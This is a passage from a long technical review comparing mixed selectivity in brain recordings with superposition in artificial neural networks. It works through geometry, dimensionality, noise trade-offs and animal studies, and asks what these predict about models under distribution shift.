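# Mixed selectivity in brains and superposition in neural networks: when mixed features help or hurt generalization

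## Mixed selectivity, dimensionality and superposition

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its activity changes with more than one variable, for instance with both the picture an animal sees and the rule it is following. A representation in an artificial neural network is in superposition when a layer carries more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. Examples are that the text is in French or that the image contains a wheel. Neuroscientists arrived at mixed selectivity through recordings from the frontal cortex, while superposition comes from interpretability research, the study of how trained networks perform their computations. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that both fields describe neurons that serve several functions, under different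 names, and recommends them as a joint case study.

Neuroscientists have a fairly developed account of when mixing features helps an animal in a new situation and when it hinders. If that account also applied to neural networks, a developer could inspect a model before release and predict which unfamiliar inputs are likely to break it. This would matter most for features that are rare in training but important in use, such as a warning sign that hardly ever appeared in the training data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent and important features tend to get their own directions, while rare ones can be packed into shared directions with little loss, and editing a packed feature may alter several others. The warning sign would probably be packed, but whether that helps or hurts is unsettled. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Feature Superposition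 in Neural Networks* and found no general result showing that superposition improves generalization or behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### Two fruits and two smells

In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) sort neurons by how they combine variables. A neuron has pure selectivity when its activity depends on only one variable. It has linear mixed selectivity when its activity is a weighted sum of its responses to several independent variables, and nonlinear mixed selectivity when its activity depends on particular combinations of variables in a way that no such sum can express.

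Their example is a mouse that learns from other mice what is safe to eat. It smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath, later finds one of the two fruits, and eats it if it matches the smell. The context C is the smell (0 for banana, 1 for strawberry), and the stimulus S is the fruit, coded the same way. Each combination of values of these task variables is a condition, so there are four conditions. In a population of three neurons, the activity of neuron 1 equals C and that of neuron 2 equals S, so both are pure. Neuron 3 can be of any type, and the table gives one example of its activity for each type.

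| Breath C (neuron 1) | Fruit S (neuron 2) | Neuron 3 if pure: 1 − S | Neuron 3 if linear mixed: 1 − (S + C)/2 | Neuron 3 if nonlinear mixed: 1 − S·C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. When neuron 3 is pure, the four points are the corners of a flat rectangle. When it is linearly mixed, the figure tilts and skews a little but stays flat, because neuron 3's activity is a weighted sum of the activities of neurons 1 and 2 plus a constant. When it is nonlinearly mixed, three points have height 1 and the fourth has height 0, so no plane passes through all four and they form a tetrahedron. Dimensionality is the number of independent directions that a population's average responses to the conditions span, and the nonlinear neuron raises it from two to three.

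The benefit appears in what a downstream neuron can compute. Suppose that neuron is a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the three activities and compares it with a threshold. This amounts to drawing a plane through the space and answering yes on one side of it. There are 16 ways to label four conditions yes or no. Two give every condition the same label, eight single out one condition against the other three, two follow the fruit, two follow the breath, and two depend on whether fruit and breath match. A linear readout of the flat code can implement all but the last two, which are the exclusive-or rule, XOR ("yes if they differ"), and its negation ("yes if they match"). The mouse needs one of these two rules.

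In a flat rectangle, the two diagonals share a midpoint, so any weighted sum of the activities has the same total over the two matching conditions as over the two mismatching ones. The weighted sum therefore cannot be above a threshold for both conditions in one pair and below it for both in the other. In the tetrahedron, the two pairs have different midpoints. If neurons 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1 and the nonlinear neuron has a weight of 2, the sum is 2 in both matching conditions and 3 in both mismatching ones. A threshold of 2.5 then separates the two pairs, and with other weights a readout can implement all 16 labelings.

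The gap is small with four conditions but widens quickly as variables are added. With three yes-or-no variables, an unmixed code supports 104 of the 256 labelings. With four, it supports 1,882 of 65,536, under 3 percent. So an animal with simple readouts can gain more from nonlinear mixing when its set of tasks is more complex. But it cannot mix everything, because twenty such variables produce over a million conditions and a population cannot span more dimensions than it has neurons. Tye and colleagues suggest that brain rhythms and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond) select which variables get mixed at a given moment.

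*The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) adds two qualifications. First, high dimensionality requires neurons that are diverse as well as nonlinear, because if every cell has the same nonlinear component, more cells of that type add no dimensions. Second, whether a single neuron counts as mixed depends on the variables the experimenter picked. A cell that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward is mixed in those terms, but might count as unmixed if the variable is the value of the action. The dimensionality of the population does not depend on that choice, because it is a property of how the points are arranged.

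Two measurements recur throughout the literature. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of linear readouts trained on each balanced two-way split of the conditions. The mouse's conditions have three such splits (by fruit, by breath and by match), and the flat code fails on the match split. Cross-condition generalization is the accuracy of a linear readout trained on some conditions and tested on others. The flat code does very well on this measure. A readout trained to tell strawberry from banana using only the two strawberry-breath conditions also works in the banana-breath conditions without retraining, because the step from one fruit to the other points the same way in both. Researchers call a geometry abstract when the code for a variable lies along the same direction whatever the other variables are.

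The tetrahedron lacks that property. With strawberry breath, the step from banana to strawberry changes both neuron 2 and the nonlinear neuron, and the natural readout is the activity of neuron 2 minus that of the nonlinear neuron, with a threshold at 0. With banana breath, the nonlinear neuron stays at 1 for both fruits. The readout still classifies the banana correctly, but the strawberry scores exactly 0, so any noise decides the answer. Kaufman and colleagues list this as one disadvantage of nonlinear mixing. Another is sensitivity to noise, because modest changes in firing can correspond to very different encodings, though they add that the extra space between points may help some readouts.

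These drawbacks are a matter of degree. If the nonlinear neuron's activity dipped only slightly in the fourth condition, the two fruit directions would be nearly parallel. XOR would still be decodable in principle, but with such a thin margin that a little noise would erase it. A prediction therefore requires knowing how much nonlinear mixing there is relative to the noise, not just that a population has some.

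### Many features in few dimensions

Superposition starts from a different shortage. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small trained networks. Let f be a list of the values of d features, and let a layer have m dimensions, with d greater than m. The activity of the layer is

h = Wf

where W is a matrix with m rows and d columns. Each column wᵢ is the direction of one feature, so h is the sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by its feature's value. In m dimensions at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular. With more features than that, some directions must overlap. If the directions have length 1, a readout along wᵢ gives

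⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is zero for perpendicular directions. The first term on the right is the wanted value. The rest is interference, which is the error in reading one feature caused by other active features whose directions overlap with its own.

Interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input, because an absent feature contributes nothing to the sum. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two yes-or-no features represented in a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that treats a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2 is correct unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and the readout detects neither. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of 100, both occur in one input out of 10,000, and the readout accounts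 for about 99 percent of the variance in each feature. A readout restricted to a weighted sum plus a constant accounts for at most 50 percent, however rare the features are.

This trade-off depends on how often the two features occur together. Suppose they begin to appear in the same inputs after the model is released. The layer and the readout have not changed, and each feature may be no more common than before, but the readout registers both as absent whenever they appear together.

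Nonlinear mixing raises the number of dimensions that a few task conditions span, whereas superposition fits many sparse features into few dimensions. The two are easy to conflate because both produce neurons that respond to several things. But in h = Wf, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of feature values, so superposition mixes features *linearly*, and linear mixing is what left the rectangle flat. The usual readouts also differ. The case for nonlinear mixing assumes a linear readout, so the code must supply the nonlinearity, while superposition relies on a nonlinear step after the weighted sum to discard small amounts of interference.

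Shi and colleagues draw the same boundary and add a result from Orhan and Ma (2015), who modelled neurons that average their responses to several stimuli and measured how well an estimator could recover each stimulus. Mixing impaired recovery more than halving the neurons' gain did. Orhan and Ma suggested that such a code might still suit a task that requires only some function of the stimuli. Whether mixing helps therefore depends on the task, since a population can be good for classifying combinations but bad for recovering their parts.

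### Why a polysemantic neuron proves neither

Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition or nonlinear mixing. For example, two neurons can each represent one feature, so that the two feature directions are perpendicular. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes the neurons' activities to (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both neurons now respond to both features. There is no superposition, because the two features fit in two dimensions. Their directions are still perpendicular, so they don't interfere, and reversing the rotation recovers both features. There is no nonlinear mixing either, because each activity is a weighted sum of the features.

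*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, repeats the warning and notes that standard feature-extraction tools can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. In language models, some of the apparent mixing may come from vocabulary. A neuron that fires for both river banks and financial banks may be responding to the shared word form, before the model has distinguished the two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that word form accounts for most of what standard metrics count as superposition, and that a small remainder is genuine superposition.

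### Do brains use superposition?

Neuroscientists agree that brains contain neurons with mixed selectivity. The claim that brains use superposition in the strict sense is stronger, since it requires more features than dimensions and a way to read the features back.

The most direct evidence comes from Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They reasoned that if features lie along overlapping directions, some directions that combine several neurons should be easier to interpret than the neurons themselves. They grouped activity patterns with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treated each cluster as a candidate direction. To score each direction, they took the images that activated it most strongly and had an image-comparison model guess which of two other images would also activate it, which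 is easy if the direction is coherent.

In an image classifier, the clusters were easier to interpret than single neurons. Klindt and colleagues then applied the method to three existing sets of brain data. The first contained the responses of 449 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area for object recognition, to 1,379 images. The clusters picked out faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters, and their advantage over single sites was at least as large as in the artificial network. The second contained the responses of 159 neurons in a macaque face area to 2,100 faces. The study that produced these data had stressed how well individual neurons matched separate, meaningful factors of a face. Klindt and colleagues also found this match, but the clusters matched the factors better. The third was a set of human brain scans, where the clusters were again easier to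 interpret than single units and also carried over better from one person to another.

This supports the view that single neurons are often the wrong unit of analysis, but it seems to be much weaker evidence for superposition. The main comparison in the classifier used 256 directions for 256 neurons, so it could not show that there were more features than neurons. A rotated code with no more features than neurons would also have its best directions off the neuron axes. Untrained networks showed the gap as well, so it need not reflect anything learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports much the same problem in language models. The units in the scans are small blocks of tissue that each pool many neurons, so they are mixtures before any analysis. The automatic score agreed reasonably well with human judgments only for the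 early layers of a network, whereas inferior temporal cortex is late in the visual system.

*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) offers a more literal parallel, using recordings from 498 neurons in 15 epilepsy patients who listened to 47 minutes of stories. Single neurons responded to many unrelated words, and the words that drove a neuron most strongly tended to be further apart in meaning than expected by chance. Yan and Hayden take this as support for superposition because language has many concepts, which rarely occur together. That is a good argument that packing would be useful, but the rotation example shows that neurons can have many meanings without packing features. Yan and Hayden's model also described each word by 100 numbers, fewer than the number of neurons recorded, so it could not have revealed more features than neurons. The recordings do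 show clear nonlinear mixing. A model in which context could reshape a neuron's response to a word outperformed one in which context only added to it, and about a quarter of the neurons showed tuning only in the model with the interaction.

Other findings point the opposite way. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, report that separate groups of neurons act in coordination to support memory for an item in its context. Chang and Tsao found that neurons in the macaque face areas respond as linear projections onto about 50 axes shared across the population, so these neurons mix features without packing in more features than there are neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* compares this result with its own data from visual area V4.

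The theoretical case assumes that the possible latent variables behind our experience outnumber the neurons available to represent them. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that they most likely do, by a wide margin. The 2026 journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, refers to "ample evidence" that neural networks encode features in superposition. The assumption about latent variables is plausible for the world as a whole, but a brain area need not represent everything in it, and no one has counted the features that any area does represent. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), a group that also includes Klindt, more cautiously treat it as an open question whether real brain activity is a sparse linear superposition. They acknowledge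 that the conserved tuning of single neurons counts against this. If features were packed along more or less arbitrary directions, one would expect different brains to mix them differently.

So applying findings from brains to models has to rely on quantities that can be measured in both, such as dimensionality, cross-condition generalization and the overlap between directions, rather than on the assumption that both do the same thing.

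### Four kinds of shift, and what would count as a prediction

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets later. "Unlike the training data" covers several situations, and mixing may help in one and hurt in another. Four matter here:

- Noise. The conditions are familiar, but the input or the activity varies at random. The question is how much room the code leaves between one response and the next.
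- New combinations. Every value is familiar, but some pairing of them never occurred in training, like a known fruit with a breath the readout never saw it with. Cross-condition generalization measures this directly.
- Changed co-occurrence. Features that used to appear separately start to appear together, or the reverse. The two features in one dimension fail in this way.
- Adversarial change. Someone searches for a small alteration of the input that does the most damage. Overlapping directions may offer an opening, since many slight interferences can add up at one readout.

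New combinations and changed co-occurrence overlap, because a pair that never occurred in training is an example of both. The distinction is still useful because the risks differ. Variables such as fruit and breath always have some value, and the risk is that the code for one depends on the other. With sparse features, which are mostly absent, the risk is that two interfere when they are present at once.

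Here, a neuroscience result counts as a prediction about models if it specifies in advance what to measure in the model on familiar inputs, the kind of readout, the shift that will follow, and whether performance will hold up or drop. For example, suppose a linear readout is trained to detect threats in English text. It should lose accuracy on French if the direction that codes for a threat turns as the language changes, but not if the directions are parallel. This counts as a prediction because the experiment could come out either way. Knowing that brains and models both contain neurons with several jobs is not enough to predict whether the readout will work on French. The measurement must also do more than identify models that were already worse at the task, since ordinary test scores would show that.

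## Monkeys recalling object sequences

Much of the case for nonlinear mixing rests on recordings from two monkeys that had to remember which two objects they had seen and in what order. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed 237 neurons that Warden and Miller had recorded in an earlier experiment. The neurons were in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in working memory and planning.

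On each trial, a monkey saw one object, waited, saw a second object and waited again. In the recognition task, it then watched another sequence and released a bar if the sequence matched. In the recall task, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the original two in the right order. The two tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so with two tasks there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

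Most neurons responded to at least one of the three variables (first object, second object and task), and a large proportion mixed them nonlinearly. One neuron responded to object C when it came first, and responded more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded to object A or D when either came second, but only in the recall task and after object C.

### Decoding a variable without selective neurons

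Neuroscientists usually call a neuron selective for the task if its average response differs between recognition and recall. Rigotti and colleagues removed this selectivity from the data by adding noise to each neuron's responses, which made the averages for the two tasks equal but kept the differences between individual conditions. They tested whether a decoder that used the whole population could still identify the task. They repeated this procedure for the first and second objects.

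With the original data, accuracy peaked near 100 percent for all three variables. With the altered data, accuracy for the task began at chance and approached the original level as the trial went on. It also rose with the number of neurons.

The geometry of the conditions helps explain this. Before any object appears, the task is the only variable, so equal averages leave nothing to decode. Once objects appear, equal averages require only that any weighted sum of the activities have the same total over the recognition conditions as over the recall conditions. This constraint rules out a perfect linear readout, as it did for the match rule in the flat rectangle. But if the code is otherwise high-dimensional, a readout can meet the constraint by getting a single condition badly wrong, which is only one in 24 here, compared with one in four in a small task.

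An experimenter who tested these altered neurons one at a time would have concluded that none carried information about the task. Someone who inspects a neural network neuron by neuron could make the same mistake.

### Estimating dimensionality from learnable labelings

Dimensionality is hard to measure directly, because noise scatters responses in all directions and can make a flat code look high-dimensional. Rigotti and colleagues therefore estimated how many labelings a linear readout could learn. With c conditions, there are 2ᶜ ways to label each condition yes or no. If a readout can learn N of them well enough to classify trials it was not trained on, then

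dimensionality ≈ log₂ N

The maximum dimensionality for 24 conditions is 24, which corresponds to about 16.8 million labelings. The formula works only when there are many conditions. In the example of the mouse and the two fruits, the flat code supports 14 of the 16 labelings, so the formula would give a dimensionality of 3.8 instead of 2.

In the delay after the second object, the estimated dimensionality of the prefrontal responses reached 24 as the readout received more neurons. Rigotti and colleagues also simulated a population of purely selective neurons with the same amount of noise. Its estimated dimensionality stayed below 8, which means fewer than 256 labelings.

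The recorded neurons tended to respond in many of the 24 conditions, and the most selective responses contributed little to the dimensionality. The recordings therefore didn't match a population in which each neuron responds to just one condition, which could also reach 24 dimensions without any complicated mixing.

The figure of 24 involves some extrapolation. To estimate what a larger population could do, Rigotti and colleagues created additional artificial neurons by relabeling the objects. For example, they took a neuron's responses to objects A, B, C and D and assigned them to B, D, A and C. This assumes that the prefrontal cortex contains neurons with the same response patterns to other objects, which seems reasonable because nothing in the task favoured a particular object. They also checked that relabeling did not itself create extra dimensions.

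They also combined neurons from different recording sessions as if they had recorded them together, which discards any noise the neurons share. Discarding this noise had no appreciable effect on decoding in their checks, but it could matter more in a much larger population, because averaging over more neurons does not remove shared noise. The result is therefore an estimate for a large population with similar statistics, not a direct measurement of 237 cells.

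### What happened when the monkeys made mistakes

If the monkeys relied on high dimensionality to choose correctly, dimensionality should be lower when they chose wrongly. The monkeys made enough mistakes to test this only in the recall task, where 121 neurons had enough correct and error trials. That task has 12 conditions, and the estimated dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials.

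A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as well on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The change was in the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses. The gap between correct and error trials remained when Rigotti and colleagues subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but became negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part. Differences in the number of trials, the average firing rate, the variability of single neurons and the fraction of active neurons did not explain the gap.

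Errors coincided with the loss of one specific component, the nonlinear responses, which a linear readout needs for rules that depend on combinations. This is stronger evidence than a general loss of signal would be, but it does not show that the loss caused the errors. A lapse of attention could weaken the nonlinear responses and separately disrupt the choice.

The error trials may also have been a mixture of different failures. If the responses on each error trial were as complex as usual, but in a way that varied from one failure to the next, no single readout would fit all of the trials and the estimated dimensionality would fall. Rigotti and colleagues favour a related explanation. They describe nonlinear mixing as "most useful but also most fragile", and suggest that influences outside the experimenter's control sometimes get mixed in with the task variables and that strongly nonlinear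 neurons are the most sensitive to them.

A causal test would have to weaken the nonlinear part of the responses, leave the object codes intact, and measure whether errors increase. Even an increase would be little evidence about new combinations, because the error trials used the same familiar conditions as the correct trials. Of the four kinds of distribution shift, this case is closest to noise.

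### Support from mice, and a study that found little mixing

Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, found a similar pattern in mice running through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls at the start were either black or white. After a delay of about a second, black walls appeared on one side and white on the other, and the mouse had to turn towards the colour it had seen at the start. The correct turn was therefore the XOR of the remembered colour and the current layout. After two to four months of training, the mice chose correctly about 90 percent of the time.

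Kira and colleagues calculated how strongly each neuron's activity favoured the correct value of a variable over the incorrect one. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation and spatial memory, the information per cell about the XOR was 86 percent lower on error trials. Decoding also showed that groups of mixed cells carried less information about the correct turn on error trials, whereas groups of pure cells showed no significant change.

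Unlike the monkeys' errors, the mice's errors were partly due to memory. On error trials, retrosplenial cells already carried less information about the starting colour during the delay. But when Kira and colleagues compared trials with the same amount of information about that colour, the XOR information was still much lower before errors. So the mice also seem to have failed to combine the colour with what they saw.

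The correct turn and the chosen turn differ only on error trials, so a cell that encoded only the mouse's choice would appear to encode the XOR on correct trials. Such cells probably don't explain the result, because early in the decision period about 85 percent of the cells with XOR information also carried information about at least one of the two cues, and cells that tracked only the choice tended to become active later.

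Kira and colleagues also used light to inhibit a large part of the retrosplenial cortex, and the mice's performance fell to 56 percent, close to chance. This is causal evidence that the mice need the area. But the light inhibited both pure and mixed neurons, so the experiment does not isolate the role of mixing.

Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found less nonlinear mixing in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*. They recorded from monkeys that compared the locations of two squares shown three seconds apart. The monkey kept its gaze still if the locations matched and looked at the second square if they differed. They counted a neuron as nonlinearly mixed if its preference for locations depended on whether a square came first or second. Only 8.7 percent of 404 prefrontal neurons and 4.4 percent of 654 parietal neurons met this criterion.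 The effect was equally strong on correct and error trials.

This was a fairly weak test of the link with errors. The statistical threshold would flag about 5 percent of neurons by chance, so the parietal figure is no higher than expected with no nonlinear mixing. The average effect in the comparison of correct and error trials was also about as large as noise alone would produce, so it had little room to fall on error trials. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the low incidence of nonlinear mixing may have hidden a decline, and that they had fewer error trials to analyze.

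The monkey's decision depended on the first location together with the second, but the analysis tested the interaction between location and order. It left out nonmatching second squares because these always appeared at the same reference location. The study shows that monkeys can do a demanding memory task while few of their neurons nonlinearly mix the variables an experimenter examines. It provides less evidence about whether nonlinear mixing matters when the correct answer depends on the variables being mixed.

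### Why separating inputs also amplifies noise

The fragility that Rigotti and colleagues describe has a geometric basis. *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization–discrimination trade-off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) models neurons that mix two sources of information, such as a context and a stimulus. Each source is a pattern of activity over its own group of input neurons. Each mixing neuron takes a randomly weighted sum of both patterns and becomes active if the sum exceeds a threshold. A linear readout then learns to classify the combinations.

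The readout has to respond differently to similar inputs when the difference matters, for example when the same stimulus appears in two contexts. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi call this discrimination. The readout also has to respond consistently to noisy copies of the same input, which they call generalization. They mean tolerance of noise, not cross-condition generalization.

Random mixing makes similar inputs easier to tell apart. Two slightly different inputs still fall on opposite sides of some neurons' thresholds, so their patterns of activity differ more than the inputs did. But the same thing happens to two noisy copies of one input. The size of the effect depends on the threshold. If the threshold is high, each input activates only a small fraction of the neurons, and two inputs have to be very similar to activate the same ones.

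As an example, suppose the context and the stimulus are random binary patterns of equal size, and the mixing layer is large with normally distributed weights. Noise flips 5 percent of the input values. The second column of the table gives the fraction of neurons whose activity the noise changes, divided by the fraction whose activity differs between two unrelated inputs. The third gives the share of variation in responses that no sum of separate responses to context and stimulus could produce.

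| Neurons active for each input | Change caused by noise | Share specific to the combination |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing layer | 0.10 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.29 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.46 | 76% |

Without mixing, noise has little effect, but the readout cannot learn XOR-like rules. With 1 percent of neurons active, most of the variation is useful for such rules, but noise moves the response almost halfway to that of an unrelated input. In populations of limited size, very sparse codes are also vulnerable because each response depends on a handful of active neurons and changes considerably if a few of them fail to respond.

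The best compromise depends on the task and the noise. In all the realistic situations that Barak, Rigotti and Fusi analysed, it was for each neuron to respond to about a tenth of the inputs. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* places random mixing at one end of this trade-off and neurons with minimal, structured selectivity at the other.

Some researchers think the drawbacks of sparse codes get too little attention. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* argues that poorer generalization is an especially serious drawback. It also argues that silent synapses and inhibitory neurons can provide the learning speed and memory capacity usually credited to sparseness.

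*Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulation of the prefrontal cortex that uses a randomly connected network. Noise in the input reduced every type of selectivity. The number of units with the most complex selectivity fell fastest, while selectivity for single variables declined more gradually. The network's performance fell along with the mixed selectivity.

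### The fruit fly's sense of smell

The fruit fly's mushroom body, the part of the brain that stores memories of smells, has a circuit much like this model. It contains about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, which receive mostly random combinations of inputs from about 50 types of smell channel. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) cites experiments in which a smell activated 59 percent of the input neurons on average, but only 6 percent of the Kenyon cells.

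Sparse activity helps keep memories separate. When a fly encounters a smell with a shock or a reward, dopamine weakens the output connections of the Kenyon cells active at the time. If another smell activates many of the same cells, it will also trigger the learned response. An inhibitory neuron connected to the Kenyon cells keeps their activity sparse. When researchers removed this inhibition, more Kenyon cells responded to each smell, and the flies became worse at learning to tell similar smells apart.

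Parnas and colleagues point out that a fly using a single cell for each smell could encode only about 2,000 smells, and would miss a smell whenever its cell failed to respond. It would also lose useful similarities between smells. Most natural smells are mixtures whose proportions vary, so a fly benefits from treating similar mixtures alike. It can do this because their Kenyon cell patterns overlap.

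The 6 percent figure is reasonably close to the theoretical optimum of 10 percent, and the mostly random connections fit the model's assumptions, but this agreement is not conclusive. The experiments mainly show that denser activity harms discrimination, while the case against sparser activity relies more on theory. Sparse firing also saves energy, so the fly might have evolved it even if noise were unimportant. The optimum also depends on the task: according to theoretical work on the cerebellum, smooth control of movement requires much denser activity than telling random stimuli apart.

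### Two opposed results on accuracy

Mixing can also make a code more reliable, which is surprising given these drawbacks. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compared pure and mixed codes that used the same amount of energy for spiking, and found that mixed codes often led to far fewer decoding errors.

In a pure code for two shapes and two colours, one neuron responds to red, one to blue, one to squares and one to triangles. A red square and a blue square each activate two neurons, including the shared square neuron. In a mixed code, each neuron responds to one combination of shape and colour, so each of these stimuli activates a single, different neuron. The two stimuli differ in the activity of two neurons under either code, but the mixed code uses half as many active neurons per stimulus. Each response can therefore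 be stronger for the same total energy, which moves the patterns further apart.

In general, suppose there are K variables and each neuron responds to a particular combination of O of their values. Johnston and colleagues measured energy as the sum of squared firing rates. The squared distance between the two most similar responses, divided by energy, is then

2O / K

So the squared distance is proportional to the number of variables each neuron combines. With two variables, it is 1 for the pure code and 2 for the mixed code. Errors become much rarer as the distance grows. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 9, a value they used in their comparisons, their approximation gives about 7 errors per million for the pure code in the example and 3 per 10 billion for the mixed one.

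The mixed code needs more neurons. With six variables of ten values each, a pure code uses 60 neurons, while a fully mixed code uses a million. Johnston and colleagues found that some mixing was still worthwhile over a wide range of conditions, even when they included the energy needed to keep the extra neurons alive.

The advantage also depends on whether the size of a mistake matters. In a fully mixed code, all the patterns are equally far apart, so a decoder that misreads an angle is as likely to be wrong by 90 degrees as by 10. With little energy available, pure codes therefore had a lower average squared error, even though they made mistakes more often. Neurons that respond to a range of similar values reduce this problem, because they make mistakes more likely to land near the correct value. *Random compressed coding with neurons* (Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues, 2025) describes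 a related trade-off for neurons with irregular responses to a continuous stimulus. Greater irregularity makes nearby values easier to distinguish but also causes occasional very large errors.

Orhan and Ma's results in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* are much less favourable to mixing. They found that separate stimuli are harder to recover when neurons average their responses to them, as many neurons in the visual cortex roughly do. The harm grew with the number of objects and was usually greater than the harm from even a large increase in noise. Mixing by division, where one stimulus scales down the response to another, was less harmful. Variation between neurons in how they weighted the objects also helped somewhat.

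Averaging the responses to two objects can make the objects harder to distinguish. Suppose the objects would separately produce responses x and y, and one neuron's activity is 0.75x + 0.25y while another's is 0.25x + 0.75y. The difference between the two neurons is 0.5(x − y), half of what it would be if each neuron responded to only one object. If the noise in each neuron stays the same, estimates of the difference between the objects become twice as uncertain. If all the weights were 0.5, the neurons would have identical activity and the difference would be lost.

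This problem comes from averaging, not from linear mixing in general. For example, rotating two feature directions by 45 degrees leaves all distances unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy when each neuron has the same amount of independent noise.

The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they model different kinds of mixing. Johnston and colleagues consider neurons that respond to specific combinations, and allow the population to grow enough to represent all of them. Orhan and Ma study averages, which make the responses to different pairs of objects more alike, and they don't add neurons to compensate. The tasks also differ. Johnston and colleagues mostly measure how often a decoder identifies the entire combination correctly, while Orhan and Ma measure how precisely it can estimate each object.

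The remaining tension, between the results of Johnston and colleagues and the model of Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, comes from where the noise enters. In their main analysis, Johnston and colleagues mix the variables perfectly and add noise to the neurons afterwards, so greater distances between patterns protect against it. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi consider noise that is already in the input, so the mixing amplifies it along with the signal. Johnston and colleagues also simulated input noise. When it shifted a variable to a nearby value, pure and mixed codes did equally badly. When it could shift a variable to any value, some of the more mixed codes did worse than the pure code.

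### Predictions for models facing noise

An animal's neurons are always noisy, so its brain can adapt to noise as it learns. Deployment may expose a model to noise that was absent from its training data. The model's weights are also trained, whereas these theories assume random weights. The optimum of 0.1 is therefore a poor guide to how many units should be active in a model. Other parts of the account give testable predictions.

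The effect of mixing should depend on where the noise enters. Blurred images and misspelled text are noise in the input, while rounding a model's activations to save memory adds noise inside the network. Suppose two models are equally accurate on clean data, but one uses nonlinear mixing to separate combinations of variables more strongly. That model should tolerate noise in its activations better. It should tolerate noise in the input worse if its layers also magnify small, irrelevant changes. A developer can measure this magnification on familiar examples before release. If training has taught the model to ignore such changes, the disadvantage should disappear.

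The monkeys' errors suggest that, as noise increases, linear readouts for combinations of variables should become unreliable before readouts for the individual variables do. For example, if a model should refuse a request only when it concerns a dangerous chemical and comes from an unverified user, its activations might still clearly represent both facts when it no longer combines them correctly. A safety monitor that checked only for the two separate facts would then miss the failure.

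Superposition requires a separate prediction because it mixes features linearly, and the results on nonlinear mixing give no reason to expect superposition to add protection against noise. It should instead be compared with averaging, which did damage by making responses more alike. Whether packing features into fewer dimensions has the same effect depends on the features' directions. Suppose a layer represents five features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, and only one feature is present at a time. A readout for one feature gives 1 when that feature is present and 0.31 when one of its neighbours is. The best threshold is halfway between these values, which leaves a margin of about 0.35 for noise, compared with 0.5 for perpendicular directions.

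Two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension do not have this problem. The readout for the first gives 1 when only the first is present, 0 when both are absent and −1 when only the second is present, so the margin is still 0.5. The readout fails when both features occur together, but otherwise it tolerates noise as well as an unpacked code does. Predicting how a model will cope with noise therefore requires knowing how much the feature directions overlap and which decoder is used, not just the number of features per dimension. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width is nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features. Decoders that search for the fewest features that explain the activity need a width roughly proportional to that number. A noise test that uses only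 linear readouts could therefore make a packed layer look more fragile than it is for the later layers that read it.

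## Generalizing across contexts in monkey and human brains

A new combination, unlike noise, requires a readout to work in a condition it was not trained on. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues developed ways to measure whether a neural code allows this in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020), and applied them to neural activity from two monkeys that had to keep track of a hidden rule.

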